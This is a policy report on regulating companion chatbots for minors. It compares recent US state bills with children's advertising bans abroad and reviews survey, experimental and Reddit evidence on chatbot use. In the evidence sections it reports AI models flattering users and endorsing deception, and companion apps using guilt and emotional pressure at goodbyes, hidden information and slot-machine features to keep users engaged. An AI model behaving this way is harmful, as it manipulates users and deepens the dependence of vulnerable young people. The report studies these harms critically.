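Their proposal still shaped the law. The committee described the bill that became Adam's Law as an attempt to build on the ballot measure's framework, and OpenAI supported it. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators made it less burdensome, and a startup group argued that its costs would fall disproportionately on small companies. The law exempts smaller operators from audits until 2032 and restricts OpenAI's own main product, which lessens the reasonable suspicion that a large company favored rules its smaller rivals can't afford.

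Google's role elsewhere is less clear. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska closely resembled an Oregon law but added limits on its reach. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could have excluded some run by Google and Meta. The bills also restricted who could sue and narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a minor. Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing. Critics saw this as the familiar practice of lobbyists supplying whole bills. An official at Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill and that Google worked with legislators provision by provision. The evidence suggests that Google lobbied over the wording,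 but does not establish that it drafted the bills. The Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Idaho bills later became law, though they could have been amended first.

Advocates also write bills. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a complete model law published for three consumer and children's groups, and two members of Congress introduced a bill with nearly the same name in July. Legislators with small staffs will use text written by others, so it makes more sense to examine each exemption than to reject a bill because a company helped with it. In *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America*, Google calls for a federal law with some real duties, including a ban on "gamified rewards" for minors and a protocol for conversations about self-harm.

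### Industry standards and their limits

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, makes the fullest argument for relying on parents and companies. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues that families differ and that a feature harmful to one child may be valuable to another. ITIF wants parents to have easy-to-use controls over usage time, rewards and flattery, and companies to build shared safety standards on what Meta and OpenAI already do. It opposes time limits set by law, partly because children can get around them by opening extra accounts or borrowing someone else's.

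The point about families is a good one, and Adam's Law partly reflects it by letting parents change the settings. The point about extra accounts applies equally to the time limits that ITIF wants parents to set. ITIF also dismisses warning labels because people click past them as they do cookie notices. Busy parents are likely to ignore optional controls too, as they did the V-chip.

Companies can also abandon standards that no law requires, as the attorneys general in Character.AI's bankruptcy fear a buyer will.

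Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, thinks parental tools are useful but should not stand alone. She writes in *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media* that her research on social media laws found these tools more effective when combined with direct restrictions on companies. She adds that parents are less likely to find out about a child's conversations with a chatbot, because no other person is involved. Half of the parents who knew about the V-chip and left it off said that an adult was usually nearby, which few parents can say when their child is typing to a chatbot on a phone in bed.

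## Advertising bans outside the United States

Quebec's ban on advertising to children was already eleven months old when the FTC's staff recommended in March 1981 that the agency give up on a ban. Sweden, the United Kingdom and Chile later restricted advertising to children too, and all four still have restrictions.

| Place | From | What the rule bans | How officials decide what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
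| Quebec | 1980 | Commercial advertising directed at children under 13, in most media | The product, its presentation, and the time and place of the advertisement |
| Sweden | 1991 | Television advertising aimed at children under 12 | The aim of the advertisement, and whether it runs beside a children's program |
| UK | 2007 | Television advertising of unhealthy food around children's programs | Children's share of the audience |
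| Chile | 2016 | Advertising of unhealthy food to children under 14 | The advertisement's content, or children's share of the audience |
| Chile | 2018 | Television advertising of the same foods from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. | The clock |
| UK | 2026 | Advertising of unhealthy food on television before 9 p.m. and in paid space online | The clock; online, whether someone paid for the space |

### Quebec's test and the Supreme Court

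Quebec's Consumer Protection Act requires officials to judge an advertisement by its context. They look at what the product is for, how the advertisement presents it, and when and where the advertisement appears. An advertisement can break the law even during a program for adults. Regulations exempt packaging, shop displays and, on certain conditions, children's magazines.

The FTC's staff rejected a ban on advertisements "aimed at" young children partly because such advertisements also appeal to slightly older children. Quebec mostly avoids that problem by setting a higher age limit, 13. The province also accepted a test that requires judgment and allows some advertising.

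The toy company Irwin Toy challenged the ban in 1980. OJEN's *Landmark Case* recounts that the company lost in the first court and then argued on appeal that the ban also violated freedom of expression under the new Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The appeal court agreed, but the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban in 1989 by three votes to two.

The majority first decided that advertising is expression protected by the Charter. *Commercial Expression Comes of Age* (1990) credits this case and one decided a few months earlier with finally settling that point. But the Charter also allows "reasonable limits" on rights if the government can justify them. To justify its limits, Quebec relied heavily on the FTC staff's 1981 report, which had recommended dropping the American ban. The majority concluded from it that television advertising aimed at young children is manipulative in itself.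 The evidence was strongest for children six and under, but the judges thought a legislature could reasonably set a higher age limit.

Irwin Toy also argued that Quebec could have used milder measures, such as industry guidelines. The majority said it would not "require legislatures to choose the least ambitious means to protect vulnerable groups". Companies could still advertise toys to parents. The dissenters thought the province had not shown enough harm to children to justify a total ban.

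### Fast food in Quebec

The best-known evidence that the ban changed what families bought comes from *Fast-Food Consumption and the Ban on Advertising Targeting Children* (Dhar and Baylis, 2011). Dhar and Baylis used surveys of household spending from 1984 to 1992. The surveys began after the ban, so they could not compare the province before and after it, and instead looked for households that the ban should have affected more than others.

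French-speaking families in Quebec mostly watched Quebec television, which had to follow the ban. English-speaking families there also watched channels from Ontario and the United States, which carried the advertisements. Households without children should have been largely unaffected in either language, and Ontario had no such ban. Dhar and Baylis tested whether French-speaking households with children in Quebec bought less fast food than the other groups' patterns would predict. This comparison removes general differences between the provinces, between the languages, and between households with and without children.

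By one estimate, Quebec's advertising ban made an affected family 13% less likely to buy fast food in a given week. Families that did buy it spent about as much as before. Across the province, the ban reduced fast-food spending by about US$88 million a year. The estimate assumes that French-speaking parents in Quebec had no other reason, specific to them, to avoid fast food, which is plausible but hard to check.

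*Food Marketing on Children's Television in Two Different Policy Environments* (Potvin Kent and colleagues, 2011) found less encouraging results among 10- to 12-year-olds in Quebec and Ontario. Quebec's ban did not seem to reduce the amount of food advertising they saw during their preferred programs, although the products and selling techniques differed. Children of that age watch a lot of programs made for general audiences, where food companies can advertise to the whole family.

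### Sweden and broadcasts from abroad

Sweden had a larger version of Quebec's problem with foreign channels. In the 1990s TV3 broadcast to Swedish viewers by satellite from England, under a British license. TV3 and TV4, a channel based in Sweden, both showed an advertisement for a children's magazine about dinosaurs, published by the Italian group De Agostini. The British regulator had approved the advertisement, but the Swedish Consumer Ombudsman went to court to stop it.

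In 1997 the European Court of Justice ruled that Sweden could enforce its ban against TV4 but not against TV3. European law made each country responsible for the broadcasters established there. It already included rules to protect minors from television advertising, though not a ban. *Court of Justice of the EC* (Kabel, 1997) explains that a country receiving a broadcast could not add a stricter rule on a subject that European law had covered. Sweden was the only EU country with a general ban on advertising to children under 12 (European Voice, 1997), so a channel that wanted to avoid the ban could base itself in any other member state.

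The ruling left Sweden free to apply its general law against misleading advertising to foreign broadcasts. The Swedish Market Court then found the dinosaur advertisement misleading and prohibited it (Hillerström, 1999, *The Market Court's Judgement in the De Agostini-Case concerning TV-Advertising*). The ombudsman therefore stopped this advertisement, but an honest one aimed at the same children could have stayed on TV3.

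The legal newsletter IRIS reported that Norway lost a parallel case over Lego and Mattel toy commercials, also on TV3. The gap was still open many years later, when *Swedish Authorities Want to Stop Alcohol Advertising and Sponsorship in UK Broadcasts* (Ullberg and Plogell, 2015) listed five channels aimed almost entirely at Swedes that broadcast under British licenses.

Sweden has nevertheless kept the ban and extended it. The ban now covers video on demand and, since a 2020 amendment, video-sharing platforms, according to Mediemyndigheten's *The Swedish Radio and Television Act*, an official translation. Advertisements on television and video on demand may not feature characters or people who are prominent in children's programs, at any hour. The American host-selling rule applies only to advertisements shown during or next to the character's own program. But European law also puts each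 video platform under the jurisdiction of the country where it is established, and YouTube's European company is in Ireland, so the new provisions probably miss much of what Swedish children watch.

Chatbot operators can serve customers from anywhere too. American states have an advantage over Sweden because they can generally enforce their consumer laws against companies based elsewhere. Congress could remove that advantage by passing a weaker chatbot law that overrides state laws.

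### What the UK's 2007 rules achieved

British regulators restricted advertising only for food high in fat, salt or sugar, and used a scoring system to decide which foods qualified. The FTC had no agreed list of this kind in 1978. In its final decision, *Television Advertising of Food and Drink Products to Children*, the communications regulator Ofcom aimed to "reduce significantly" how much of this advertising children under 16 saw. It had at first planned to protect only those under 10.

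The rules removed the advertisements from children's channels and from other programs "of particular appeal" to children aged 4 to 15. A program qualified if children's share of its audience was at least 20% higher than their share of the population. Children made up about 16% of the national viewing panel, so the threshold was roughly 19% of the audience. Ofcom's *Impact assessment food advertising to children* noted that this test did not necessarily capture the programs most children watched, since those also had many adult viewers. Ofcom accepted the same compromise that had troubled the FTC's staff because it wanted to interfere as little as possible with adults' television.

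Ofcom's final review, in 2010, found that children were seeing 37% less of this advertising than in 2005. Just Food reported that the fall was 52% for children aged four to nine but only 22% for those aged 10 to 15, and that Ofcom had predicted an overall fall of 41%. The younger children probably benefited more because they watched children's channels more.

Adams, Tyrrell and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Restrictions on Television Food Advertising to Children*, found almost no improvement. They combined viewing figures with records of every advertisement shown in one English region during a week in October 2006 and a week in July 2009, more than a million in all. Companies had obeyed the rules almost perfectly, and the only breach the researchers could confirm was one showing of one advertisement. Yet unhealthy food's share of the advertising children watched was 6.1% in the first week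 and 7.0% in the second. The researchers reported no significant change, though their raw counts suggest a small increase. Among viewers of all ages, the share rose from 5.7% to 8.7%, perhaps because companies moved the advertisements to other channels and times.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Ofcom measured how much of this advertising children saw, while Adams and colleagues measured its share of all advertising. Ofcom also started from 2005, so its figure includes any cuts that companies made voluntarily before the rules began. It used full years of data, which is an advantage over the two single weeks, in different seasons, that Adams and colleagues compared. But Adams and colleagues looked up the nutritional content of particular products, and they criticized Ofcom for classifying foods differently before and after the rules. Young children probably did see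 less of this advertising, as Ofcom found, but it is uncertain how much of the fall the rules caused.

Evidence on purchases is more favorable. *Changes in household food and drink purchases following restrictions* cites a study that found that, after the rules became compulsory, households with children spent £14.90 less per person each quarter on unhealthy food and £5.60 less on unhealthy drinks. But if exposure hardly changed, the rules are unlikely to have caused such a large drop, and growing concern about obesity may explain part of it.

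### The wider British rules of 2026

According to the government's *Equality assessment introducing further advertising restrictions on TV and online*, by 2017 nearly 60% of food advertisements on four leading channels between 6 and 9 p.m., when children's viewing peaks, were for unhealthy products. Online spending on food and drink advertising had risen by 450% in seven years.

Parliament responded in 2022 with a law that applies regardless of who is watching. Television and on-demand services may not advertise "less healthy" food between 5:30 a.m. and 9 p.m., and nobody may run paid online ads for it at any hour. The start date moved from January 2023 to October 2025 and then to January 5, 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2026). Food companies promised to comply voluntarily from October 2025, but a House of Lords committee considered the promise unenforceable (Taylor Wessing,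 *HFSS promotion placement and advertising March 2026 update*, 2026).

The exemptions are large. Businesses with fewer than 250 employees can keep advertising as before, according to the law firm Wiggin. The online ban covers only paid advertising, so a company can still promote its products on its own website and social media accounts. Companies can also advertise a brand as long as the advertisement does not make a less healthy product "identifiable". The government delayed the start the second time to write this exemption into law.

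Bird & Bird's *Navigating the new HFSS advertising restrictions* describes how the Advertising Standards Authority, which enforces the rules day to day, began with online banners from two supermarkets. *M&M’s character infringes UK food advert rules* (Bhowmik, 2026) reports a harder case in July, when the Authority banned an advertisement because of one of the candy's cartoon characters. The character is a piece of candy with a face, so anyone who recognizes it can identify the product. By December, the Authority had rebuked Mars, which makes M&M's, again, according to *Mars rebuked again by UK watchdog over HFSS ad rules* (Bhowmik, 2026).

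It is easier to establish whether people can recognize a product than what a company intended. The FCC never found a comparable test for cartoons based on toys, but a legislature could use one for a chatbot that plays a toy character.

ADPH's *Ban on adverts for less healthy food and drinks comes into force* (2026) repeats British officials' forecast that the rules will remove up to 7.2 billion calories a year from children's diets and prevent about 20,000 cases of childhood obesity. The forecast calorie reduction is modest, at less than two calories a day for each of the UK's more than 12 million children under 16.

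### Chile's labels and advertising rules

Chile restricted advertising as part of a broader food law. From June 2016, packaged foods high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories had to carry black warning labels. Schools could not sell these foods, and companies could not market them to children under 14. On television, the restriction covered children's programs and any program whose audience was at least 20% children under 14. Companies also could not use child-directed techniques, such as cartoon characters, to advertise these foods elsewhere.

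*Associations between exposure to advertising of foods high in fats* cites research estimating that children's minutes of exposure fell by 44% to 58% as a result. Chile's audience threshold was about the same as Britain's, so the threshold alone does not explain Chile's better result. The rule on child-directed techniques probably helped. Manufacturers also changed recipes to avoid the labels, so some of the advertisements children still saw were for products the law no longer covered.

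Chile added its daytime ban in 2018. Dillman Carpentier and colleagues (2023), in *Restricting child-directed ads is effective, but adding a time-based ban is better*, found that children then saw 73% fewer television advertisements for the regulated foods than before the law. This is useful evidence for Britain's new approach because Chile tried the audience threshold before adding the daytime ban.

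*An evaluation of Chile's Law of Food Labeling and Advertising on sugar-sweetened beverage purchases from 2015 to 2017* (Taillie et al., 2020) estimated that households also bought about 24% less of the drinks that required a warning label than expected from earlier trends. It is not known how much of this drop the advertising rules caused, because the labels and school rules started on the same day as them. *Changes in household food and drink purchases following restrictions* also notes that researchers have found no evidence linking lower exposure to advertising to lower consumption.

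### Why these rules lasted

Legislatures wrote most of these restrictions, which fits the American pattern. The British rules of 2007 are an exception, since a regulator, Ofcom, adopted them and they lasted. But Ofcom had the government's support, whereas Congress turned against the FTC. Legislation did not guarantee speed either, since the later British rules were delayed by three years.

Companies obeyed rules with clear tests, but those rules did not ensure that children saw much less advertising. Britain's 2007 rule was precise enough for companies to follow almost without error, but they could still advertise during the family programs that older children watched. Quebec's test is much vaguer, yet the province has kept it for 46 years and it may have reduced fast-food purchases. Chile had the largest measured drop in exposure, after its government stopped trying to pick out children's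 programs and applied its restrictions to the whole day. Such a rule also deprives adults of advertisements they could have judged for themselves, a loss the FTC's staff were unwilling to impose in 1981. That loss is easier to defend when the rule restricts only unhealthy food than it would have been under the FTC's proposed ban on all advertising.

Constitutional law explains only part of the contrast with the United States, because the FTC's proposal failed without any court striking it down. The First Amendment does more to explain why nobody has successfully revived the idea. American courts usually ask whether a narrower restriction on advertising would have achieved the same purpose. The majority in *Irwin Toy* did not hold Quebec to the mildest option, and even so the ban survived by only one vote.

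## Evidence on what companion chatbots do to minors

Researchers could judge the advertising rules in Quebec, Britain and Chile by what children saw or what their families bought. Research on companion chatbots is less advanced. Surveys give a fair idea of how many minors use them, but most of the experiments that can show cause and effect recruited adults. Much of what lawmakers know about minors' experiences with chatbots comes from lawsuits, surveys and Reddit posts.

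### How many minors use chatbots for company

Published figures run from about one teenager in eight to nearly three in four, mostly because researchers asked different questions.

The highest figures for use come from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17. Of these, 72% said they had used an AI companion at least once, 52% at least a few times a month and 13% every day. The definition was broad and, according to a presentation by co-author Michael Robb, included chatting "about your day, interests, or anything on your mind". A single conversation about a favorite band could therefore count, although homework help did not.

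McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked about specific uses instead in *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers of the same ages in the autumn of 2025. Although 64% used chatbots, only 16% had ever used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. RAND researchers got a similar result when they asked about seeking mental health advice from AI while feeling sad, angry or nervous, according to PsyPost's *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots*.

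The wording of a question can greatly change how common companion use appears to be. The Jed Foundation's *Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 5,500 students at schools enrolled in the suicide prevention charity's programs. Just over one in ten talked to AI for companionship, but nearly three in five had used it when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. The second figure would include a student who was stressed about a chemistry test and asked AI for help with the chemistry.

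Two other recent surveys give figures in between. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, or about 32% of all children that age. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that a third of the more than 16,000 people Gallup surveyed had used AI as a companion, but they were aged 15 to 22, so some were adults.

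| What the survey asked about | Respondents | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever using an AI companion | US, ages 13–17 | 72% | Common Sense Media, 2025 |
| Using AI when sad, stressed or lonely | US middle and high school students | Nearly 60% | The Jed Foundation |
| Using AI as a companion | 16 countries, ages 15–22 | 33% | Gallup, from Gault |
| Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | US, ages 9–17 | About 32% | Common Sense Media, 2026 |
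| Using a chatbot for casual conversation | US, ages 13–17 | 16% | McClain and colleagues |
| Seeking mental health advice from AI | US, ages 12–21 | About 13% | RAND, from PsyPost |
| Using a chatbot for emotional support or advice | US, ages 13–17 | 12% | McClain and colleagues |

The Pew figures are probably the best guide to American teenagers, because the sample was nationally representative and the questions named particular uses. But they are a year old, and use has probably grown since. Even 12% would be more than two million teenagers. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found fairly similar figures for adults, with 10% using chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship.

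Many users are younger than the companies' own rules allow. Most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, but 58% of children aged 9 to 12 in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey had used one.

### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after his death.

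The deaths, the boys' heavy use of chatbots and the lawsuits are matters of record, but the claim that the chatbots helped cause the deaths is an allegation. Advocates sometimes present it as fact. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) says that a Character.AI chatbot "convinced the boy to kill himself". No trial tested that claim. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) notes that Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. A settlement does not establish whether the chatbots contributed to the deaths.

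The number of users also makes individual cases hard to interpret. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, which would make about 1.2 million people a week, of all ages. With so many users in distress, some would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect on them. A transcript can still show that a company's safeguards failed a child in danger, which is easier to establish than what caused the death.

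### Experiments and studies over time

The strongest study design is a randomized trial, which assigns chatbots to participants by chance so that the groups should otherwise be alike. The clearest results are about flattery and come from studies of adults.

Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers in a *Science* study, which also found that people trust flattering AI more. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot left participants less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel, and more convinced that they were right. Peart and colleagues describe a longer experiment with 1,364 American adults. After three weeks, those with a deliberately flattering assistant were nearly as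 inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. These experiments did not test whether flattery has the same effect on a 14-year-old who has fallen out with a friend, though it is easy to imagine.

Trials of loneliness and habit have given less clear results. In a four-week trial with 981 adults, those who used a chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and less socializing. But participants chose how long to talk, so the lonelier ones may have talked more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a trial that assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This counts against the view that companions are addictive by nature. It is weaker evidence about the minority who become dependent,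 since a trial that small would include few of them. The trial was also not designed to study adolescents.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* uses a second-best design, surveying the same students three times. Students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second round were less lonely in the third. But feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety later, and social anxiety predicted more loneliness. The researchers could not get a stable result from the statistical model that separates changes within one student from lasting differences between students, so they presented the results as predictions rather than proof of cause. The participants were college students, not schoolchildren.

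Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR (*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026) that preliminary data suggest children with worse mental health seek out AI, and that using it may then make their problems worse. Her team has a study of middle school students awaiting publication.

For now, most of the data on minors come from surveys taken at a single point in time. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. This comparison counts all AI use, including homework, so it is only loosely about companionship. In the Jed Foundation's more specific survey, students who used AI for companionship or emotional support were lonelier and more likely to have had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide. Gallup also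 found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend. All three organizations cautioned that unhappy children may be turning to AI, rather than AI making children unhappy.

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, treats dependence and reduced time with other people as documented in some groups of users. It adds that nobody has measured how much dependence or lost time chatbots cause in the population as a whole. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cautions that findings on adults do not automatically apply to adolescents, though it argues that adolescents may well be more sensitive to human-like systems.

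### What users write about their own dependence

Posts on Reddit describe harm in more detail than any survey, but the people who write them are not typical users.

Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, studied minors most directly. They analyzed 318 posts on Character.AI's forum by users who identified themselves as 13 to 17. They compared the posts with six signs that psychologists use to recognize behavioral addiction:

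- the activity dominates a person's thoughts
- the person uses it to change their mood
- they need more of it over time
- they feel distress without it
- it conflicts with the rest of their life
- they relapse after trying to stop

The researchers found all six. Many teenagers had started using the chatbots for support or creative play, and some later described lost sleep, falling grades and strained friendships. Some stopped when they noticed the harm or became busier offline. Others left because the company's restrictions frustrated them, which suggests that making a product less appealing can help some heavy users quit. The posts cannot show how common any of this is, because the researchers found them by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy".

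*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a larger study by some of the same researchers, drew 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts that a language model judged teenagers had probably written. Nobody verified the ages, but in a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of the model's "teenager" labels were correct, so the sample probably includes a few adults. Users described finding comfort, exploring who they were and rehearsing difficult conversations, but also becoming dependent and withdrawing from other people. Users who knew the companion was artificial still felt guilt, a sense of obligation or grief, which is a problem for laws that rely on reminding children that they are talking to a machine.

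The largest study probably includes few minors. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) draws on 248,830 posts from seven Reddit forums, but 62% came from the forum for Replika, which officially admits only adults. The researchers extracted 8,207 accounts of conversations from the posts and sorted the companions into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and guardian. They linked romantic partners most often with mood changes (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption of everyday life was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%).

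If that pattern holds for minors, a law aimed only at romantic chatbots would miss much of the problem. But people often look for a coach because their lives are already going badly, so the coaching may not have caused the disruption. The researchers also inferred the signs of addiction from what users wrote, without diagnosing anyone.

For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected 253 Character.AI chat logs donated by 11 people aged 13 to 21, and showed excerpts to eight parents and 13 experts on child development. Parents tended to see high risk in a single mention of suicide or a single flirtation. Experts looked for repetition, such as a child who kept returning to self-harm or relied on the chatbot for weeks. A parent and an expert can therefore disagree about whether the same transcript shows harm.

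### Tests of the products

Other researchers have examined the chatbots rather than their users, so no minors took part.

Rauh and colleagues used a script to test five popular companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi). Every app had design features that pushed users to spend more money or time. The researchers recorded 87 instances of misleading, hidden or delayed information. Linky included slot machine games. Replika's character kept a diary, which added to the impression that it went on living while the app was closed. In a separate audit, five of six companion apps responded to goodbyes with guilt or other emotional pressure.

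An audit shows what a company built, but not how the product affects children. That evidence may be enough for a law that forbids a particular feature.

Peart and colleagues tested whether assistants notice distress that a user reveals gradually. They wrote a 21-message conversation about everyday matters, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. They put all five signs in the last message in one version and spread them through the conversation in the other. Three mental health support workers had decided beforehand what a good response would be.

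Most models did poorly across more than 7,400 conversations. When the signs appeared together, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 gave a good enough response in 26% to 59% of conversations. When the signs were spread out, that fell to between 3% and 6%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did better, at 68% to 97% and 59% to 87%.

Companies' own tests can make their products look safer than they are. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 raised compliance with its rules on delusion, psychosis and mania from 27% to 93%, but many such tests put a clear sign of trouble in a single message. State laws have a similar gap. California's SB 243 and New York's 2025 law require a response when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so a chatbot could miss signs of trouble spread across several messages without breaking either law. Newer models may do better, but companies will know only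 if they test them on conversations like these.

### The benefits users report

Evidence of benefit has much the same weaknesses as evidence of harm. Agarwal and colleagues counted 11,245 benefits and 10,852 harms in the posts they studied, and the same users often reported both.

Some benefits are modest. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that before a chemistry test he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. The parents and experts whom Yu and colleagues interviewed thought age-appropriate conversations could help teenagers practice for real relationships and learn about boundaries.

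The Jed Foundation's *AI can be a bridge to care* describes a national survey of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, 12% of whom had used generative AI for their mental health. Nearly two-thirds of those users said they turned to it because they had no one they trusted. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* reports that many felt better at first, but the relief did not reliably last. Experiences were worse when AI replaced professional care than when it was one of several sources of help.

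The most serious claim is that companions save lives. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a proposed agenda for clinical research, reports that a small proportion of users have said a companion prevented a suicide attempt. It adds that feeling helped does not establish that a product is safe. The same caution applies to users who blame a chatbot for their distress. In a British poll of adults who had used chatbots for their mental health, 20% said this had helped them avoid a possible crisis and 9% said it had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide.

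There is better evidence for chatbots that deliver a set course of therapy, including randomized trials that found short-term relief of symptoms. Those results do not apply to companion chatbots that improvise their replies.

### Precaution or another media panic

Brookings argues for acting now by comparing companions with medicines. New drugs and medical devices go through years of testing before sale, while companies release chatbots and wait to see what happens. Brookings says society made this mistake with social media and should not repeat it, and it supports barring minors from companions altogether. The US Surgeon General's office has also called for urgent action. Stephanie Haridopolos, one of its officials, said at a congressional briefing in July 2026 that history would judge inaction too.

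The comparison with medicine supports testing more than a ban, because drug regulators weigh benefits as well as risks and approve many drugs for children. Brookings also concedes that studies of harm from companions "are just emerging". A precautionary ban would take companions away from some minors who say they have no one else to talk to.

ITIF considers the concern about chatbots a moral panic. It argues that adults said similar things about television, video games and social media, and that "addiction" is not an accurate medical term for chatbot use. It also argues that chatbots differ widely, whereas tobacco harms every child who uses it, whatever the brand. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues take dependence seriously but share part of this view. They mostly avoid the word "addiction" and note that heavy use is not harmful unless it causes distress or impairs daily life.

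However, earlier panics do not show that this one is baseless. Critics mocked the FTC's concern about advertising in 1978, but the hearings largely confirmed that the youngest children did not understand ads. ITIF accepts that child suicides establish a clear need for regulation, and it wants Congress to fund more research because the effects are poorly understood. The disagreement is about what to do until that research is done.

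Whether the evidence is strong enough to justify a rule may depend on the rule. Tests have already shown that many assistants miss signs of distress, so regulators could require better responses without first proving that chatbots cause loneliness. The case for a ban or a time limit depends much more on whether ordinary use is harmful, and the evidence on that question is weak for minors.

### Studies that could change minds

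Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, suggest judging a companion's harm against both a world without it and a world with a better-designed one. The first comparison matters for a ban, and the second for rules on design.

Researchers could make the second comparison with a randomized trial. They should recruit only teenagers who already use a companion, because it would be wrong to give a distressed 13-year-old a product that might be dangerous. With their parents' consent, some would be randomly assigned versions with less flattery, no memory of earlier chats or a daily time limit. If after several months they slept better and saw more of their friends than those using the standard version, ITIF would find it harder to dismiss rules requiring such changes. Legislators would have little reason to impose those rules if the trial found no difference.

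For the first comparison, the clinical research agenda proposes following young people over time and recording their chatbot use, mood and suicidal thoughts often enough to catch day-to-day changes. The research would include adolescents at high risk, such as those recently in a psychiatric hospital. Frequent records could show whether a teenager feels worse after using a chatbot more than usual or uses it more after feeling worse. The research would also track whether chatbot use delays professional treatment, a harm that a survey about mood would not measure.

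New laws and company policies give researchers another way to study how companion chatbots affect minors. Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, and state laws start on different dates, with Oregon and Washington six months ahead of Idaho and Nebraska. Researchers could compare teenagers' sleep, loneliness and use of counseling across those states, much as Dhar and Baylis compared households in Quebec and Ontario. If lonely teenagers did worse after losing access, the case for a ban would be weaker. Suicide is so rare that only a very large study could detect a change, and the companies hold the most accurate records of use.

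## What the US Constitution and Congress allow states to require

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech against the states as well as the federal government, so a state that restricts speech may have to prove in court that the restriction prevents harm. The thin evidence on minors and companion chatbots is therefore a legal problem as well as a scientific one. Courts gave regulators unusual freedom to restrict television, but their reasons mostly do not apply to chatbots. Congress can also override state laws, and it is considering several bills that might do so.

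### Why courts allowed more regulation of television

In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made stations give airtime to people they had attacked. Far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government had to choose who got one. The Court reasoned that the government could therefore require license holders to serve the public. The FCC relied on this argument in 1996 to justify its three-hour guideline on educational programs.

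*FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978) added another reason to allow regulation of broadcasts: they enter the home uninvited, and even children too young to read can hear them. A New York radio station had played a comedian's monologue about swear words at two in the afternoon, and a father complained that he had heard it while driving with his young son. The Court voted five to four to let the FCC reprimand the station.

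Chatbots are not scarce, and a user has to open one and type. A companion that messages a 13-year-old at midnight comes closer to the intrusion in *Pacifica*. But in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the Court refused to extend its broadcasting cases to the internet and struck down the main parts of a federal law against sending indecent material to minors online. Most websites then had no practical way to check ages, so they could obey the law only by removing material that adults had a right to see.

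### How strictly courts review a law

Outside broadcasting, the result depends heavily on which test a judge applies.

| Test | When courts usually apply it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law does not restrict protected speech | A reasonable link between the law and a legitimate aim |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law restricts speech regardless of its content, or restricts advertising | An important aim, and a burden on speech not substantially greater than necessary |
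| Strict scrutiny | The law depends on what the speech says | A compelling aim, and no less restrictive way to achieve it |

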